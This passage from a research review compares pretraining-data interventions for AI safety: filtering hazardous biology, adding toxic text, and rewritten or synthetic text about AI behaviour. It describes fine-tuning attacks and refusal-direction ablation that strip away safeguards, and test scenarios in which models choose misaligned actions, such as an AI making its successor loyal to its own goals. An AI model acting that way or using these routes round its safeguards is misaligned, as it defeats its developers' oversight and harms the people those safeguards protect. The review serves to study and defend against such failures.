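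Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues reply that REPO never trains against Perspective. But its toxic examples came from a probe fitted to comments that Jigsaw had released, and Perspective, which is also Jigsaw's, then graded the result, so much the same idea of toxicity shaped both the training and the test. The paper has no human raters, who would be a useful check. No one will be able to repeat the scoring after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day.

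## Keeping text out of pretraining: facts compared with dispositions

Every correction discussed so far starts with a model that has already learned the unwanted content. A developer can instead delete the relevant text before pretraining. Testing this takes a lot of compute because each version of the filter requires pretraining another model. Teams that have tried it found that filtering worked well against knowledge of hazardous biology but poorly against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests, and these results seem to conflict.

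### Filtering out facts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning the kind of biology that the WMDP benchmark tests. The benchmark's questions are a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with too few of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. This stage takes very little computation. A small classifier then checks whether each remaining document is really about the subject, so that the filter doesn't remove a harmless article just for mentioning pathogens. The whole filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

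The researchers pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of more instructive and specialised text. Their strictest filter removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A milder version added the classifier in the second phase and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents.

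The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the hazardous subject, they scored no better than chance when they judged each answer separately, and somewhat better than chance when they were given all the options together. Multiple-choice scores can be misleading here because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

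They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous subject. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. In earlier work, such safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of them, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text much as RMU does. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. Unlike an unlearned model, a filtered model has to learn the facts for the first time.

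O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run more. They expect obtaining good training text to be the greater obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP benchmark and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using the missing information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the abstract in the prompt. So the models lacked the facts but could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts this way, and it worked well combined with filtering, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. If a model's weights are private, its ability to use supplied facts could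 be useful, since a company could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing ones.

The team also tried to strengthen the models' ignorance by training them on deliberately false biology. This had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even false text taught them enough vocabulary to guess better.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

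Li and colleagues did the opposite with toxicity. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying share of posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. Across versions, that share rose from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and the whole corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

They expected the added text to help because of an experiment with a tiny network that had to represent more features than it had dimensions. When a feature was rare in the training data, its direction overlapped heavily with those of other features, and adding examples of that feature reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, steering against it may therefore disturb unrelated features. In Olmo-1B, linear probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate after pretraining with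 25% toxic data than with none, and more parts of the network distinguished toxic text very well.

The researchers then corrected the models in several ways. Their main method was to steer 30 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, at three strengths. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on 10% toxic data. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text shows how much the correction damaged the model:

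| Correction | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% toxic | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28 | 8 | 20 | 14 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

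Including toxic data in pretraining made the model more toxic before steering but less toxic after it. Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates this gain, because medium and strong steering also did more damage to the model trained on toxic data. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, nearly doubling its perplexity. Comparing settings with similar results is fairer. On Toxigen, weak steering of the model trained on toxic data beat strong steering of the clean one (16 against 20) and did much less damage. The advantage was smaller on the other prompts, where weak steering of the model trained on toxic data matched medium steering of the clean one, with a slightly lower loss.

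Adding toxic data also helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below that of the model trained on clean data. After DPO, the Toxigen score fell from 39 with clean data to 27 with 10% or 15% toxic data, then rose to 29 with 20%. Toxic data improved the results of supervised fine-tuning by less than two points at any share. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

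They didn't test whether the corrections survived further training. 4chan posts differ from ordinary web pages in style as well as toxicity, so the models may have partly learned to distinguish the forum's style rather than toxicity.

### Teaching about harm during pretraining

A developer can teach a model about harmful behaviour without training it on raw abuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite much of the harmful text. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short educational articles on ethics.

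They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave them all the same safety training, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned the models on school maths problems and measured compliance again:

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests after maths training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
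| Text rated 0, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and filtered output | about 8% |

Filtering alone produced a slightly worse model than no filtering. For the last row, the researchers scattered a special warning token through harmful text during pretraining. As the finished model writes a reply, a search procedure repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. Adding the token only during fine-tuning left compliance at about 30%. The search procedure is a form of reweighting and, like steering, doesn't protect against people who run the weights themselves and leave it out.

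Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when this material first appeared. Models that saw only safe text throughout pretraining were again the least safe before any post-training. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were trained on safe text alone at first, with the rewritten material added after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Including the rewritten material from the start made safe and harmful text easiest for a linear probe to separate, and worked best with the search procedure. These findings agree with the earlier results but aren't independent of them, since all five researchers had worked on the first study and they reused its data.

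### A conjecture that would reconcile the results

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why filtering pretraining data protected against biological knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance. Scientific facts are precise, and a model can learn them only from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A propensity, such as being toxic or trying to comply with any request, doesn't require precise knowledge. They suggest that a model may need exposure to bad behaviour to resist it.

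This might be right because facts are largely independent, so an attacker has to teach thousands of them one at a time. A disposition to insult people is closer to a single choice that the model applies everywhere, using knowledge it needs for other purposes. A developer who filtered every insult out of the rude model's training data would still leave it with words for animals and illnesses, and with stories about what embarrasses people. A few examples might be enough to teach it to combine these into insults.

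Some evidence supports the conjecture. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a series of examples in the prompt could also make them misbehave. However, the experiments on facts and on dispositions measured success differently. The biology tests measure whether a model knows an answer, while the safety tests measure whether it tries to comply with a dangerous request, which it can do without knowing anything useful. Filtering could therefore have removed much of the hazardous knowledge from the *Safety Pretraining* models without improving their compliance scores.

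The conjecture also combines two properties, precision and rarity, that a better experiment would separate. Some precise facts, such as the year the Second World War ended, appear in a vast number of documents, while a researcher could invent a peculiar habit that appears in only a few. If rarity determines whether filtering works, filtering should prevent a model from learning the habit but not the date.

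It would count against the conjecture if a model pretrained without examples of some disposition resisted thousands of steps of training towards it, or if a model pretrained without a body of precise, rare facts learned them as fast as an unlearned model recovers them. Jain and colleagues' experiment with plot twists gives slight evidence about the first possibility. Their control model, which had never seen a twist, at first learned the habit more slowly than the model that had unlearned it, but eventually overtook that model. Filtering out the habit delayed it without preventing it, as the conjecture predicts, but these were very small models writing very simple stories.

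### Pretraining on text about AI

Several studies from 2026 remove, add or relabel text about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave, including science fiction and safety research. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text without most discussion of AI, which a blocklist found in 9.3% of the documents. They trained the other two on unfiltered text with about 1% invented documents added, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations choose badly for one model and well for the other.

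The test asked each model to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the goals its developers specified or to the system's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training:

| Pretraining text | Questions the invented documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
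| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the good action. Filtering strengthened that preference, although on a broad reading of the conjecture it shouldn't help with dispositions. But adding good examples helped much more, and combining them with filtering was about as effective as adding them alone. The invented documents often describe an AI system that considers the bad action and rejects it, so the model trained on them learned about both actions.

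After identical post-training, and when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as toxic text made toxicity easier to correct in Olmo-1B.

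In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful text and inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written list of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. They compared the resulting 3-billion-parameter models with one trained on ordinary text and a filtered one that never learned to predict the harmful documents. When the reflections appeared from the start, the model made the risky choice in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model did, and it ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values. The ordinary and filtered models both ranked learning and creativity highest.

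These preferences weakened after further training on chemistry, though they remained stronger in the models with early reflections. But compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. It rose in every version, so filtering did not prevent the loss of resistance. Mixing 5% safety examples into the chemistry data restored it.

In a third study, added text gave a model lasting knowledge but only a fragile preference. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They did this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit recommended the same choice. When the two later conflicted,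 the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, though, the model knew the charter as well as before and was about as likely to say it preferred rules to profit.

This experiment adds text rather than filtering it, and it uses one artificial task, but it shows that a fact and the disposition that goes with it can respond quite differently to the same small amount of later training. Results elsewhere are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, Anthropic found that the effects of training on documents about a model's values can persist through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI found that they tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason.

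Relabelling is a form of reweighting, because it ties bad behaviour to a particular context instead of removing it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 120 billion parameters a new token and 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave where that token appears, but behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with the token in every prompt. Without the token, the model later gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but had not read the documents. On unrelated tests, misaligned behaviour fell from 41% to 17%. Prompts that resembled the training prompts could still trigger the bad behaviour. The method worked less reliably on a smaller and a larger model, and it did no better overall than ordinary inoculation prompting,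 which needs no special documents.

The 2026 studies therefore support the conjecture only in part. Only Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues compared adding good examples with filtering out bad text. In both studies, adding good examples throughout pretraining shaped the model's dispositions more. Tice and colleagues' filtered model shows that filtering can still help, perhaps because it removed the characters an AI assistant is most likely to imitate. None of the four studies ran the decisive test, which would be to filter out text showing a disposition and then train the model towards that disposition for as long as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained their model on biology.

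### Must a model understand a wrong to avoid it?

Several of these researchers explain their results by arguing that a model has to learn about bad behaviour to recognise it, and has to recognise it to avoid it in unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues point out that people often say toxic things without realising it, because they don't know all the ways a remark can hurt. Maini and colleagues compare pretraining to raising children, who learn about violence and injustice in settings where an adult can explain them.

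The argument doesn't apply to wrongs that need special means. A model that doesn't know the relevant biology can't reveal it, whether or not it recognises the request as dangerous. This is one reason filtering can work for facts even if the argument is correct about dispositions. Insulting someone takes no special means, so a model that doesn't recognise insults has little to stop it from producing one.

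Recognising a wrong also takes less knowledge than committing it. A model can learn that nerve agents kill people and that it should refuse to help make them without learning any chemistry. It is less clear whether rewritten text can teach a model everything it needs to know about abuse. In a small version of their experiment, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents. The model's score for following the list of values fell almost to that of an ordinary model, so learning to predict the raw text may have contributed something that the reflections did not.

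Some evidence also suggests that understanding isn't the whole explanation. In Olmo-1B, the ability to detect toxicity kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose, but steering worked best at 10%. If better understanding were all that made a model easier to correct, steering should have kept improving too. Understanding is also not enough by itself. A skilled bully understands insults very well, and the ship-assigning model could explain and endorse its charter but usually broke it.

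A model's understanding of harmful text may even help an attacker. Minder and colleagues removed the direction in each model's activations that leads to refusals. All the models then complied with many more harmful requests, and those trained with reflections lost the most resistance. The researchers suggest that a sharper internal distinction between harmful and harmless text gives an attacker a clearer target. If so, a model that is easy to steer towards courtesy because it represents toxicity clearly could be just as easy to steer towards abuse.
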